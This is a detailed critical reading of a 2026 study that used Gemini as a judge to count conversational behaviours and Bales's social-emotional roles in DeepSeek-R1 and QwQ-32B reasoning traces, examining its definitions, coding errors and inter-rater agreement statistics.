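# How the 2026 "societies of thought" study detected simulated voices in AI reasoning traces

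## The study and what it set out to measure

Since 2024, developers have trained some large language models to write at length about a problem before answering. These are called reasoning models, and the text they write before the answer is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined the traces of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They reported that the traces read more like several people talking through a problem than one person working alone.

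Junsol Kim, Shiyang Lai, Nino Scherrer, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Evans wrote the study. All of them except Lai work for Google. Kim, Lai and Evans are at the University of Chicago, and Agüera y Arcas and Evans are also at the Santa Fe Institute.

Reinforcement learning sets reasoning models apart from instruction-tuned ones. The model attempts problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the kinds of text that led to correct answers more likely. In reasoning models, this training produces a habit of long deliberation. An instruction-tuned model has learned to follow requests and lacks that habit, though it will write out steps when a user asks for them. The sample prompts that Kim and colleagues print give DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model, the same instruction as DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to put step-by-step reasoning between two tags and not to answer without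 it. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an independent close reading on the forum LessWrong, makes the same observation in a technical note. Every model in the study produced a trace, but the instruction-tuned models did so because the prompt told them to.

### The hypothesis

Longer reasoning traces tend to go with better answers, but Kim and colleagues argue that length alone does not explain the improvement. Earlier researchers had associated success with habits such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach, and had linked those habits to words like "wait" and "but". Few had asked whether such words are characteristic of conversation. Kim and colleagues hypothesise that reinforcement learning favours text resembling an exchange between several parties because such text leads to correct answers more often.

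The study draws on social science as much as computer science. Kim and colleagues cite Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), which argues that human reasoning evolved mainly as a social process. They also cite experiments in which groups outperform individuals on reasoning tasks, and draw on Mikhail Bakhtin, Charles Horton Cooley and George Herbert Mead, who saw private thought as a kind of internalised conversation. The name "society of thought" recalls Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* (1987), which describes intelligence as the product of many interacting agents.

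Kim and colleagues define a society of thought as "text generation that simulates social exchange among multiple perspectives", with the perspectives taking competing conversational roles to widen the range of ideas. This definition contains a descriptive claim and a functional one, which need different evidence. An annotator can count the traces that look like an exchange. To test whether the exchange widens the range of ideas, and whether that produces the better answers, researchers have to intervene by changing how conversational the text is and measuring the effect on accuracy. In the abstract, Kim and colleagues combine the two claims when they write that enhanced reasoning emerges from simulating such interactions, which a count alone cannot establish.

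A single model writes each reasoning trace. DeepSeek-R1, for example, produces every token in sequence, without speaker labels, so any "voice" has to be inferred from the text. In the multi-agent systems that Kim and colleagues use as a contrast, developers have separate models exchange messages, and there is a record of which model wrote what. Working on a chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 wrote: "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." Kim and colleagues give this sentence as an example of perspective shift and conflict. The Decoder's news report on the study, *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"*, presents it both as the model arguing with itself and as the model catching its own mistake. Both descriptions fit the sentence, and a chemist working alone could have written the same thing.

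The authors write that their goal is "not to take sides" on whether a trace is discourse among a simulated group of people or one computational mind's simulation of such discourse. They add that the distinction becomes unclear, since on some theories individual minds develop out of simulated interaction. The newsletter Import AI (2026) went further. It took the paper, along with other recent findings, as a sign that language models must represent other perspectives or other minds to solve hard problems, and described the models as in that sense "becoming alive".

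The LessWrong reader seems too generous in praising the authors for being consistently careful to write of "perspectives" and avoid the human overtones of "personas". The word "persona" appears several times in the paper, including in the heading of the prompt for identifying perspectives. In a passage on a small model in training, the authors also describe two "simulated personas" that recognise their collectivity by writing "we". The paper states a neutral position, but its wording tends to suggest a group.

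### The problems and the six models

Kim and colleagues drew 8,262 problems from six families of benchmarks, which are standard public test sets.

| Benchmark | What the problems involve | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| BigBench Hard | 24 tasks in logic, language and keeping track of objects | 4,436 |
| MATH (Hard) | Difficult mathematics, from algebra to pre-calculus | 1,145 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1,015 |
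| MUSR | Murder mysteries, object placement, team allocation | 710 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 524 |
| MMLU-Pro | Advanced knowledge across many subjects | 432 |

More than half the problems come from BigBench Hard, and several of its tasks are very easy for a modern model. On a seven-point difficulty scale, problems that ask for the value of a Boolean expression (a chain of trues and falses) average 1.17, while GPQA's main set averages 5.50. Readers can therefore learn little about difficult science questions from an average over the whole collection.

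GPQA's three sets are nested inside one another, so some of the 1,015 questions must enter the sample more than once. Kim and colleagues describe MUSR in their methods as symbolic and mathematical reasoning, but it is more accurately described in their list of tasks, as murder mysteries and team allocations. Because IFEval's answers are hard to grade, they leave it out when they model how the traces relate to accuracy, which reduces the set to 7,738.

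Six models each answered every problem once, producing 49,572 traces. The prompts contained no worked examples. The authors set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to 0.6. At zero, a model always picks the most likely token. Because there is only one trace per model for each problem, the data cannot show how much a model's trace would change if it tried the same problem again. This variation should mostly average out over thousands of problems, but it is a reason not to rely on any one trace.

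The comparison rests on two matched pairs:

- DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) with DeepSeek-V3 (instruction-tuned). Both have 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and both descend from DeepSeek-V3-Base.
- QwQ-32B (reasoning) with Qwen-2.5-32B-IT (instruction-tuned). Both have about 32 billion parameters and descend from Qwen-2.5-32B.

The two models in each pair share a base model, which was first trained on a huge body of text. Later training turns a base model into one that follows instructions or reasons at length. Because the models in a pair have the same size and early training, a systematic difference between their traces should come from the later training. A difference between DeepSeek-R1 and a small model from another company could also come from size or early training, among other things. All six models attempted the same problems, so the researchers can compare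 traces problem by problem.

Matching does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, though, because the two models in a pair may differ in all of their later training, including any example texts that the developers had them imitate. A difference within a pair is therefore evidence about the combined effect of that training. Kim and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of reward in the experiments where they trained small models themselves.

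Two further instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.3-70B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-IT, have no reasoning counterpart in the study. They show whether instruction-tuned models of other sizes write like DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-IT. The authors also mention OpenAI's o-series as an example of reasoning models, but they took no traces from it. OpenAI does not publish the o-series' raw traces, whereas anyone can run DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B and read their full traces.

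### A language model as annotator

Nearly fifty thousand traces, some pages long, are too many to annotate by hand. Kim and colleagues instead used an LLM judge, a language model that classifies text according to written instructions and returns labels or numbers. Their main judge was Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro. To count conversational behaviours, for example, they gave it each trace with a short definition of each behaviour and told it to return only whole numbers, with 0 for any behaviour that was absent. A program can then collect the numbers for analysis.

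The judge has access only to the text of the trace, not to the internal activity of the model that wrote it. The prompts as printed do not name that model, although differences in style might still reveal which model it was. The judge's counts are interpretations, as a human coder's would be, and they depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. If a prompt gives "Wait, that can't be right" as an example of conflict between perspectives, it instructs the judge to count as conflict a sentence that might equally be self-correction.

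To check Gemini's annotations, the authors had a human rater and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 annotate samples of the same material, then measured how far the results agreed with Gemini's. Using a rival company's model is sensible because many of the authors work for Google. But agreement shows only that different readers apply the same instructions in much the same way, not whether those instructions pick out several voices or one writer with a habit of second-guessing. The LessWrong reader similarly thinks the authors found something real, but that exactly what they found is less clear.

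Kim and colleagues used this setup to count four conversational behaviours (question-answering, perspective shift, conflict of perspectives and reconciliation) and twelve socio-emotional roles from research on small groups, and compared the results within the model pairs. They had the judge divide traces into separate voices with personalities and expertise, and tested that procedure on transcripts of human debates. They also looked for a feature tied to conversation in a smaller model, amplified it, and observed the effect on the model's text and answers. Finally, they tracked the conversational behaviours in a small model as it learned an arithmetic puzzle.

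### Versions, venue and data

Kim and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 15 January 2026. The record showed only one version on 20 January, and no revision has surfaced since. Figures attributed to the study in this report come from that version, including its supplementary tables.

Google Research's publication page for the paper has a different abstract, apparently from an earlier draft. The page credits only Kim, Evans and Lai (2026), and the abstract mentions DeepSeek-R1 but not QwQ-32B. In that abstract, conversational behaviours and socio-emotional roles account for "over 60%" of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy. The January abstract gives no percentage, and a later figure caption in that version gives the share as more than 20%, so the 60% figure is best treated as superseded. The Google page also includes a claim that training on dialogues speeds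 up later learning even when the dialogues reach wrong answers. The January version omits this claim, and its corresponding experiment used only dialogues that reached correct solutions.

Evans presented the work on 10 March 2026, the first day of a workshop whose programme appears in *Social Reasoning and the Ecology of Thought* (2026) from IVADO, a research consortium in Montreal. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* also has an entry on the website of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which met in Seoul in July 2026. The entry includes the January abstract but no track or session, and is not enough to show that the paper was part of the main conference. Google Research's list of its accepted papers, *Google at ICML 2026* (2026), includes another paper with Lai and Evans among its authors but omits this one. The paper was more likely presented at an ICML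 workshop, though Google's list may be incomplete.

Kim and colleagues do not say whether their code or data are available, and the annotated traces do not appear to be public. They printed the judge's prompts, the main training settings and several traces annotated segment by segment. Another team could generate new traces from the same models and run the same prompts on them, but it would need Google to keep offering the same version of Gemini. It could recheck the original annotations only in the printed examples.

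## Counting questions, shifts, conflicts and reconciliations

The study's simplest measurement is a count of the four conversational behaviours. Kim and colleagues prompted Gemini-2.5-Pro to read one whole reasoning trace at a time and return a count for each behaviour. They reused the prompt on traces from their later experiments.

The prompt includes neither the problem nor the correct answer. The judge returns only totals, so when it reports three conflicts in a long trace, nobody can look up which passages it counted. The prompt also doesn't specify how much text makes up one instance or whether one sentence can count under two headings, so both are left to the judge each time.

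### The four definitions

Each definition is one sentence long. Three of the four include example phrases, and the last column of the table describes in ordinary words what fits each definition.

| Behaviour | Definition in the prompt | Example phrases in the prompt | Ordinary words for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | "A question is posed and later answered, as in conversations" | "How do we know? Well..."; "Why...? Because..."; "Let's try X...? This gives us Y"; "What if...? Then..." | asking, wondering, trying something out |
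| Perspective shift | A move to a different "idea, viewpoint, assumption, or approach, as in conversations" | none | switching, starting again, trying another way |
| Conflict of perspectives | "Expressions of disagreement, correction, or tension with another perspective" | "Wait, that can't be right..."; "No, actually..."; "This contradicts..." | challenging, doubting, correcting |
| Reconciliation | "Conflicting views are integrated or resolved into a coherent synthesis" | "So perhaps both are true if..."; "Combining these insights..."; "This resolves the tension..." | settling, combining, compromising |

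The definition of conflict includes correction, so it covers both challenging someone else's claim and correcting one's own slip. Under this definition, a person who writes a sum, says "no, actually" and changes a digit has produced a conflict of perspectives. In the body of the paper, Kim and colleagues describe conflict more strictly, as a sharp contrast between competing viewpoints, but the judge did not receive that wording.

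The example "Let's try X...? This gives us Y" similarly widens question-answering to include ordinary problem solving, where each attempt can count as a question and each result as its answer. Perspective shift covers any move to a new approach, such as a student giving up on factoring an equation and using the quadratic formula instead. Reconciliation is closest to its label, since it requires views that first conflict and then come together.

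Two of the definitions end with "as in conversations". The phrase could restrict the count to passages that sound like talk, or it could just be a comparison. Gemini seems to have treated it as a comparison, judging by the worked examples in the supplement.

### A chemistry trace in 57 segments

The longest of those examples is an excerpt from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on an organic chemistry question. A chemist heats one ring-shaped compound with two portions of another, then treats the product in three more steps. The task is to determine whether the final product contains 10, 8, 7 or 4 chemically distinct hydrogen atoms. The excerpt ends while DeepSeek-R1 is still on the early steps, and the paper does not give the model's answer.

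Gemini divided this trace among five voices, and the printed version starts a new segment wherever the voice changes. Each of the 57 segments has its own codes. The table gives the codes for seven segments and the total.

| Segment of DeepSeek-R1's trace | Question-answering | Shift | Conflict | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening: the answer choices and a description of the starting compounds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
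| A survey of what sodium iodide might do | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| "But it's combined with two equivalents of the other diene..." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes, that makes sense", followed by the next steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "But with two equivalents, likely two additions." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "But in this case, the dienophile is norbornadiene..." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A proposed name for the product, ending "derivative? No." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
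| All 57 segments | 13 | 58 | 36 | 7 |

The line ending "derivative? No." received the most codes for its length. In it, DeepSeek-R1 proposes a chemical name and rejects it in the next word. Gemini counted question-answering and conflict, and under the study's other coding schemes it counted a request for information, a disagreement, a sign of tension, a verification and a backtracking. Each of the seven codes fits its definition well enough, but they all describe the same event. When several of these counts rise together, the increases are not separate pieces of evidence.

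The codes for the opening segment are harder to defend. DeepSeek-R1 repeats the choices and describes the starting compounds, but there is no view yet for another voice to oppose. Gemini still found a question with an answer, a shift and a conflict. The conflict is probably in the last sentence, which likens one compound to a benzene derivative and then adds that it is "a diene, not aromatic", though most readers would call that a qualification.

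The word "but" seems to matter a good deal to Gemini's count of conflicts. It occurs six times in the survey of sodium iodide's possible effects, where Gemini counted five conflicts. Gemini was not simply matching the word, because it gave no codes to the sentence that begins "But it's combined with two equivalents", which adds a fact. "But with two equivalents, likely two additions" is fairly counted as a conflict, since it contradicts the previous sentence's suggestion that the compound adds only once. Gemini also counted a conflict in "But in this case, the dienophile is norbornadiene", which is doubtful because DeepSeek-R1 is moving from a textbook example to the molecule in the question and corrects nothing.

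The question-answering code covers more than explicit questions. The printed text contains five question marks, each in a different segment, and Gemini coded all five segments as question-answering. The other eight instances are in segments without a question mark. Some of these segments contain lines such as "Let's look at the structure" or "Let's sketch it", which fit the "Let's try X" example in the prompt.

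The codes are still not arbitrary, because a human reader would find plenty of doubt and self-correction in the trace without them. Early on, DeepSeek-R1 asks whether a certain name fits, answers "No", and explains which carbon atoms rule it out. The judge supplies a number, which depends on how much text the judge receives at once.

### Segments and whole traces

The segments add up to 58 shifts and 36 conflicts, in a text that stops well before the answer. For GPQA's graduate-level questions, Kim and colleagues report averages of about seven shifts and six conflicts per whole trace. A total of 58 shifts would be more than twelve standard deviations above the average. Probably the printed codes come from running the prompt on each segment separately, and Gemini counts far fewer shifts and conflicts when it reads a whole trace at once. The paper's statistics use whole-trace counts, so the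 printed codes are a poor guide to the size of those counts, though they do show what kinds of passage qualify.

In another printed trace, Gemini coded almost the same text twice. DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." In the annotated version, a passage of eleven segments appears again as a single block with one more sentence at the end, apparently because two sentences open with the same ten words and the segmenting program mistook one for the other. Gemini counted 2 instances of question-answering, 8 shifts, 4 conflicts and 3 reconciliations in the separate segments, and 2 instances of question-answering, 5 shifts, 5 conflicts and 3 reconciliations in the block. At paragraph length, the counts look fairly steady, apart from the shifts.

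### DeepSeek-V3 on the same problems

DeepSeek-V3 worked through the chemistry question in four steps with headings and a short passage on symmetry. It called the exact structure of the first product "unclear" but built on it anyway. Its final answer of 8, which it called "a reasonable estimate", was wrong. Gemini treated the trace as one voice and one segment, and counted one instance of question-answering and nothing else.

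DeepSeek-V3 does differ from DeepSeek-R1, since it never retracts anything it has written. But the difference looks larger than it is in the printed numbers, which compare the sum of 57 small counts with one count of a whole text. DeepSeek-V3 also leaves some questions open, such as whether the first reaction is a Diels-Alder cycloaddition or a substitution, and Gemini counted no shift there. Gemini did count one when DeepSeek-R1 wrote, in a one-sentence segment, that some bonds "could be dienophiles or dienes".

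In one paragraph, DeepSeek-V3's answer to the rewriting task describes considering some synonyms, finding "burning fire" redundant, and choosing "hurled" and "flames". Gemini, the judge, identified only one perspective in this text but counted two perspective shifts, one conflict of perspectives and one reconciliation. A trace can therefore score on three of the four behaviours even when the judge finds only one voice in it, so the counts alone are not evidence that a trace contains several voices.

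### Agreement with other raters

Kim and colleagues used ICC(3,1), an intraclass correlation coefficient on which 1 means perfect consistency, to measure how closely GPT-5.2 and the human rater agreed with Gemini's counts.

| Behaviour | Gemini and GPT-5.2 | Gemini and the human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | .856 | .634 |
| Perspective shift | .849 | .737 |
| Conflict of perspectives | .912 | .864 |
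| Reconciliation | .804 | .664 |
| Mean | .855 | .725 |

The paper's main figure for agreement with the human rater, .756, is an average that also includes the socio-emotional roles, on which agreement was somewhat higher. Under a common guideline from Koo and Li, values from .5 to .75 are moderate, .75 to .9 good, and above .9 excellent. Agreement with the human rater is therefore good for conflict and moderate for the other three behaviours. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* describes agreement with both raters as strong, which is fair for GPT-5.2 but overstates agreement with the human.

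The coefficient compares two kinds of variation: how much the traces differ from one another, and how inconsistently the raters score them. *Reliability of a Wearable Motion Tracking System for the Clinical Evaluation*, a study of neck movement that used the same statistic, gives the formula:

ICC(3,1) = (MSr − MSe) / (MSr + (k − 1) × MSe)

Here MSr is the mean square between traces, which grows as the traces' scores differ more. MSe is the residual mean square, the variation left after accounting for differences between traces and each rater's general level. The number of raters, k, is 2 in each comparison. If the two raters' scores differ by the same amount on every trace, MSe is zero and the coefficient is 1.

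Because ICC(3,1) allows for each rater's general level, a constant difference between raters does not lower it. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two-Way ANOVA Models* writes each score as the sum of an overall mean, an item effect, a rater effect and error. A rater who always counts two more than a colleague has a larger rater effect, but the formula for ICC(3,1) does not include that effect. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* accordingly lists ICC(3,1) as a measure of consistency and ICC(2,1) as a measure of absolute agreement.

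Suppose a human and a judge count conflicts in four traces:

| | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C | Trace D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Judge | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

MSr is 3.33, MSe is 0, and ICC(3,1) is 1. ICC(2,1), which also counts the gap between the two raters, is .45. The human finds more than one conflict in two of the traces, while the judge finds more than one in all four. This matters because Kim and colleagues compare models by the share of traces that show a behaviour more than once. They do not report each rater's average count, so a reader cannot tell whether Gemini gives higher counts than a person would.

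### The 80 traces

The sample consists of 30 traces on the general problems and 50 from the training of Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model that was learning the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. The paper describes this sample only once, after the agreement figures for the cognitive behaviours, but the figures for the conversational behaviours presumably come from the same 80 traces.

Countdown traces are an odd basis for judging how well raters recognise a conversation. Kim and colleagues print one in which the model lists four attempted sums, and none reaches the target of 14. Gemini counted four instances of question-answering and four conflicts of perspectives in that list, though the closest it comes to disagreement is a remark such as "This does not equal 14." Two raters could agree closely on the number of failed sums and still disagree about what counts as conflict in a chemistry argument. The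 list may also help explain why question-answering has the lowest human agreement, since a person might look for actual questions while Gemini also counts attempts.

Pooling two such different kinds of trace can also raise the coefficient by itself. If one rater counts 1, 1, 2 and 2 in four short traces and the other counts 1, 2, 1 and 2, ICC(3,1) is 0, since the raters agree no better than chance. If the counts for four long traces follow the same pattern but are eight higher (9, 9, 10, 10 against 9, 10, 9, 10), the coefficient is again 0. For all eight traces together it is .98, because both raters count far more in the long traces than in the short ones. The real data are surely less extreme, but separate coefficients for the 30 general traces and the 50 Countdown traces would have been more informative than one for the whole sample.

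Kim and colleagues give no confidence intervals either. With 80 traces, the standard method gives a 95% interval of roughly .48 to .75 around the .634 for question-answering, so the agreement could be anywhere from borderline poor to borderline good.

### LLM judges in other studies

The study used only one human rater, so it can't show how well two people would agree on these counts. The figure of .634 may reflect a weakness in Gemini or a vague definition. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) did measure agreement among people. It compared two LLM judges with nine human raters, whose scores correlated at .967 on average, so disagreement among the humans could explain little of any gap between them and the judges.

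*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, measured agreement on its most finely divided code, which has four options for what becomes of a disputed claim. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was .52 between the AI judge and a human, and only .54 between two humans. Even when both humans chose the same option, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four options into two, according to whether the model kept or dropped its claim, raised the match to 85.2%. People could well find the boundary between a shift and a conflict similarly hard to draw, and a judge could well draw it differently from them.

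Agreement also varies between labels within a single study. For *BiasTrace* (2026), two people labelled 100 reasoning traces for behaviours connected with biased answers. The LLM judge's agreement with them reached kappas of .64 to .84 on labels such as overthinking, but only .30 to .46 on others, such as acknowledging a bias. The researchers dropped two labels that fell below .3. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), LLM judges matched human annotators 83% of the time on backtracking and 85% on checking a result from several perspectives. This task was easier, however, because it involved judging which of two texts showed a strategy more explicitly and required no counting.

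In Kim and colleagues' figures, Gemini agrees better with GPT-5.2 than with the human on every behaviour, and the gap is widest for question-answering. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that LLM judges tend to agree with one another more than human annotators do while bringing biases of their own, so their agreement on subjective questions can hide a real difference of opinion. The pattern did not hold in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), where GPT-4o marked behaviours in reasoning traces as present or absent. Its kappas with three other LLM judges were only .46 to .56, but a manual check of 120 traces gave .902. That check covered just six of the behaviours, and the judges had agreed least on the more ambiguous ones.

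*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared LLMs and crowd workers with human coders on texts from 14 papers. On Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, the LLMs averaged .329 and the crowd workers .199. These results give no reason to prefer hurried human annotators, though even the LLMs' level of agreement would worry most researchers. Performance on one task is a weak guide to performance on another, and Bavaresco (2025) recommends checking LLM judges against human annotations for each task before using them. Kim and colleagues did this, so their counts are better supported than many.

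The most useful addition would be a measure of bias. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used an LLM judge to score reasoning traces about chemistry experiments. It reports the level of agreement between the judge and the human, along with the judge's score minus the human's. Kim and colleagues could calculate this difference from the 80 traces they already have.

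## Coding social and emotional roles with Bales's categories

For their second count, Kim and colleagues used Interaction Process Analysis, a sociological scheme that Robert Bales developed at Harvard in the late 1940s for observing small groups. Gemini-2.5-Pro again did the counting, this time of twelve kinds of contribution to a discussion, such as asking for an opinion or showing tension.

### Observing people in a room

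In *Interaction Process Analysis*, Bales (1950) dates the first steps toward his categories to the autumn of 1946, when seven members of his department met regularly to discuss people they were studying at the Harvard Psychological Clinic. Observers sat at one end of the room and tried to invent a category on the spot for each remark. The list went through eleven or twelve major revisions and ranged from five categories to more than eighty. Bales describes the final twelve as a compromise between what his theory required and what a moderately trained observer could tell apart while people were talking.

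Bales (1950) demonstrates the scoring in *A Set of Categories for the Analysis of Small Group Interaction* with an imaginary meeting of five people. The chairman reminds everyone that they had agreed to look at the budget, and the observer writes "1-0" beside "gives orientation", because member 1 has spoken to the whole group. Member 2 asks the chairman whether anybody has gone over the spending so far, and the observer writes "2-1" beside "asks for orientation". Later, member 5 sighs and examines his fingernails, which the observer scores as tension with "5-y", where y stands for the self. Each score records the kind of act, who performed it and whom it was directed at. A trained observer makes 10 to 20 of these scores a minute.

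The twelve categories fall into four areas: questions, attempted answers, positive reactions and negative reactions. Kim and colleagues keep these areas but call them asking, giving, positive and negative roles. The study uses the 1950 version of the system, although according to *Robert Freed Bales group observation and interaction processes*, a revised system called SYMLOG followed in 1970.

### The definitions in the prompt

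The prompt first describes Gemini as an expert in Bales's method. It then calls the text a "chain-of-thought or group interaction transcript", without specifying which. The table gives the prompt's definition of each category and the average number of instances in a DeepSeek-R1 trace.

| Group | Role | Definition in the prompt | Mean per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Asks for orientation | requests information, repetition, or confirmation | 2.67 |
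| Asking | Asks for opinion | requests evaluation, analysis, or expression of feeling | 0.50 |
| Asking | Asks for suggestion | requests possible ways of action or direction | 0.18 |
| Giving | Gives orientation | provides objective or verifiable information, repeats, clarifies, confirms | 29.67 |
| Giving | Gives opinion | gives evaluation, analysis, expresses feeling or wish | 19.25 |
| Giving | Gives suggestion | gives direction, implying autonomy ("should", "need to", "let us") | 9.04 |
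| Positive | Agrees | shows passive acceptance, understands, concurs, complies | 3.59 |
| Positive | Shows tension release | jokes, laughs, shows satisfaction | 0.50 |
| Positive | Shows solidarity | raises other's status, gives help, reward | 0.00 |
| Negative | Shows tension | expresses uncertainty, asks for help, withdraws from the field | 3.82 |
| Negative | Disagrees | shows passive rejection, formality, or withholds help | 2.56 |
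| Negative | Shows antagonism | deflates other's status, defends or asserts self | 0.00 |

Most of this wording comes straight from the chart in Bales's article. He calls these phrases "only catch-phrases" and says that each category also has an extended definition. He also regards intensive training of observers as part of the method. Gemini may have learned the extended definitions from its training text, but the prompt does not include them.

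Two small changes make the scheme easier to apply to a lone writer. On Bales's chart, a suggestion implies autonomy "for other". The prompt drops those two words and adds "let us" as an example, so "Let's look at the structure" qualifies even if the writer is not addressing anyone else. The chart's entry for tension lists asking for help and withdrawing, and the prompt adds expressing uncertainty. Bales's full definitions may have been broad enough to cover both changes. Still, the addition to tension has a large effect on the results because DeepSeek-R1 constantly expresses uncertainty.

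### What "positive" and "negative" contain

For their main analyses, Kim and colleagues add up the three counts in each group. DeepSeek-R1's negative roles total 6.38 per trace, 60% of them tension and 40% disagreement. Its positive roles total 4.09, 88% of them agreement. QwQ-32B's negative roles total 12.74, and about three quarters of them (9.65) are tension.

The passages Gemini coded as tension in the chemistry trace include DeepSeek-R1's remark that a compound's name "might be a misnomer" and a proposed name for the product that ends with "or something". Gemini also coded the question "Norbornadiene as a dienophile?" as tension, but coded the excerpt's four other questions as asking for orientation. The only agreement in the excerpt is "Yes, that makes sense", which responds to an idea in DeepSeek-R1's own previous paragraph.

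The negative emotional roles are mostly hedges and corrections, which are milder than the "socio-emotional roles that characterize sharp back-and-forth conversation" mentioned in the abstract. The definition of disagreement does not fit the traces well either. When DeepSeek-R1 proposes a name and then writes "No", it shows neither formality nor a refusal to help. Gemini presumably applied the ordinary meaning of "disagrees" rather than the full definition.

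Bales published totals for the 22,970 scores from all the groups he had observed up to then, which included nursery school children, students, married couples and college faculty. Converting his totals and the study's averages into percentages allows a rough comparison.

| Group of roles | Bales's groups of people | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving | 56.4% | 80.7% | 94.5% |
| Asking | 9.6% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
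| Positive | 20.5% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| Negative | 13.4% | 8.9% | 4.1% |

Only large differences mean much, because Bales scored each act as it happened, while Gemini estimated totals for a finished text. Bales also scored nods and laughter, which a written trace cannot contain, and this must explain part of the gap in positive roles. Even so, DeepSeek-R1's traces fall between DeepSeek-V3's and a human discussion, and four fifths of the acts Gemini counted in them give information, opinions or suggestions.

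### "I flung my hatred into the burning fire"

The sentence-rewriting trace contains the clearest coding error in the supplement. Gemini counted antagonism in five of the trace's 39 segments, and each of the five consists almost entirely of a candidate sentence.

| Segment | Roles that Gemini counted |
|---|---|
| "I hurled my hatred into the fiery blaze." | antagonism 1 |
| "Final decision", then "I hurled my hatred into the flames." | opinion 1, antagonism 1 |
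| "I will choose", then "I hurled my hatred into the flames.", then a remark about writing the response | opinion 1, orientation 1 |
| "Possible rewrites", then three numbered sentences about hatred or animosity | suggestion 3, orientation 1 |
| An objection that "deep-seated" was not in the original | suggestion 1, disagreement 1 |

The prompt defines antagonism as lowering someone's status or asserting oneself, and no one in this trace does either. Most likely, Gemini, coding one segment at a time, mistook a bare sentence about hurling hatred for the speaker's own hostility. When the surrounding words showed that the sentence was a draft, as in the numbered list, Gemini usually coded it as a suggestion. Small differences in wording could change the code, since Gemini coded the same rewrite as antagonism after "Final decision" but not after "I will choose".

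The passage that Gemini coded twice helps check this explanation because it includes two of the five supposedly antagonistic sentences. When Gemini coded the passage as a single block, it counted ten suggestions and no antagonism.

This error probably did little harm to the study's averages, which come from whole traces. Antagonism in DeepSeek-R1 has a mean that rounds to 0.00, so there are at most 41 instances in all 8,262 traces. The standard deviation, 0.13, is too large for each instance to be in a different trace, so a few traces must contain several. For example, six traces with five instances each would produce both figures. Some of those instances might be misreadings of the same kind, but there are too few to change the averages much.

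The printed example is more misleading than the averages. Antagonism accounts for five of the nine negative codes in this trace, so a reader who took it as typical would misunderstand what the negative group contains. The example also shows that Gemini can code what a text is about as if it were what the writer is doing. That risk presumably falls when Gemini is given more context.

### Agreement on the four groups

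Kim and colleagues checked the role counts in the same way as the conversational behaviours, using ICC(3,1).

| Group of roles | Gemini and GPT-5.2 | Gemini and the human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | .939 | .836 |
| Giving | .864 | .666 |
| Positive | .939 | .870 |
| Negative | .838 | .779 |

Agreement with the human rater averages .788. It is good for three of the groups and moderate for the giving group. Questions are easier to spot than statements. A long trace can contain dozens of statements, and the prompt does not define what counts as one instance, so two careful readers could easily reach different totals.

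These figures apply only to the merged groups. If one rater finds four instances of tension in a trace and no disagreement, and another finds four disagreements and no tension, their negative totals match even though they have described the trace differently. Kim and colleagues also present results for the twelve separate roles, but they do not report how well the raters agreed on those. They also do not describe any training for the human rater, which Bales would have considered necessary.

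### The Jaccard index

A discussion usually involves give and take, so Kim and colleagues measured how often asking appeared in the same trace as giving, and positive roles in the same trace as negative ones. For each pair, they calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of traces containing both roles divided by the number containing at least one.

If negative roles appeared in six of ten traces, positive roles in five, and both in four, then seven traces would contain at least one of the two, and the index would be 4/7, or .57. An index of 1 would mean that every trace with one kind of role also had the other.

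The index rises when both roles become more common, even if they are unrelated, so a higher index does not necessarily show that a model "coordinates roles reciprocally", as Kim and colleagues interpret it. If two unrelated roles each appear in 20% of traces, both will appear in 4% and at least one in 36%, which gives an index of .11. If each appears in 90%, the index is .82. DeepSeek-R1 shows more of both emotional groups than DeepSeek-V3, so its index would be higher even if its positive and negative remarks were unrelated.

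The index has a different problem with asking and giving, because nearly every trace gives information. If all ten traces in a sample do so and four also ask, the index is 4/10, which is just the share that ask, so it adds nothing to the count of questions. In the supplementary results, the row labelled as the index for positive and negative roles has almost exactly the same figures as the row for asking alone. The index for asking and giving would be expected to have those figures, so Kim and colleagues may have switched the labels on the two index rows.

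The index also doesn't account for order. It counts a question in the first line and an unrelated fact two pages later as a pair. Bales's notation could have distinguished such a pair from a real exchange, because "2-1" followed by "1-2" shows one member asking and another replying.

### One writer scored as a group

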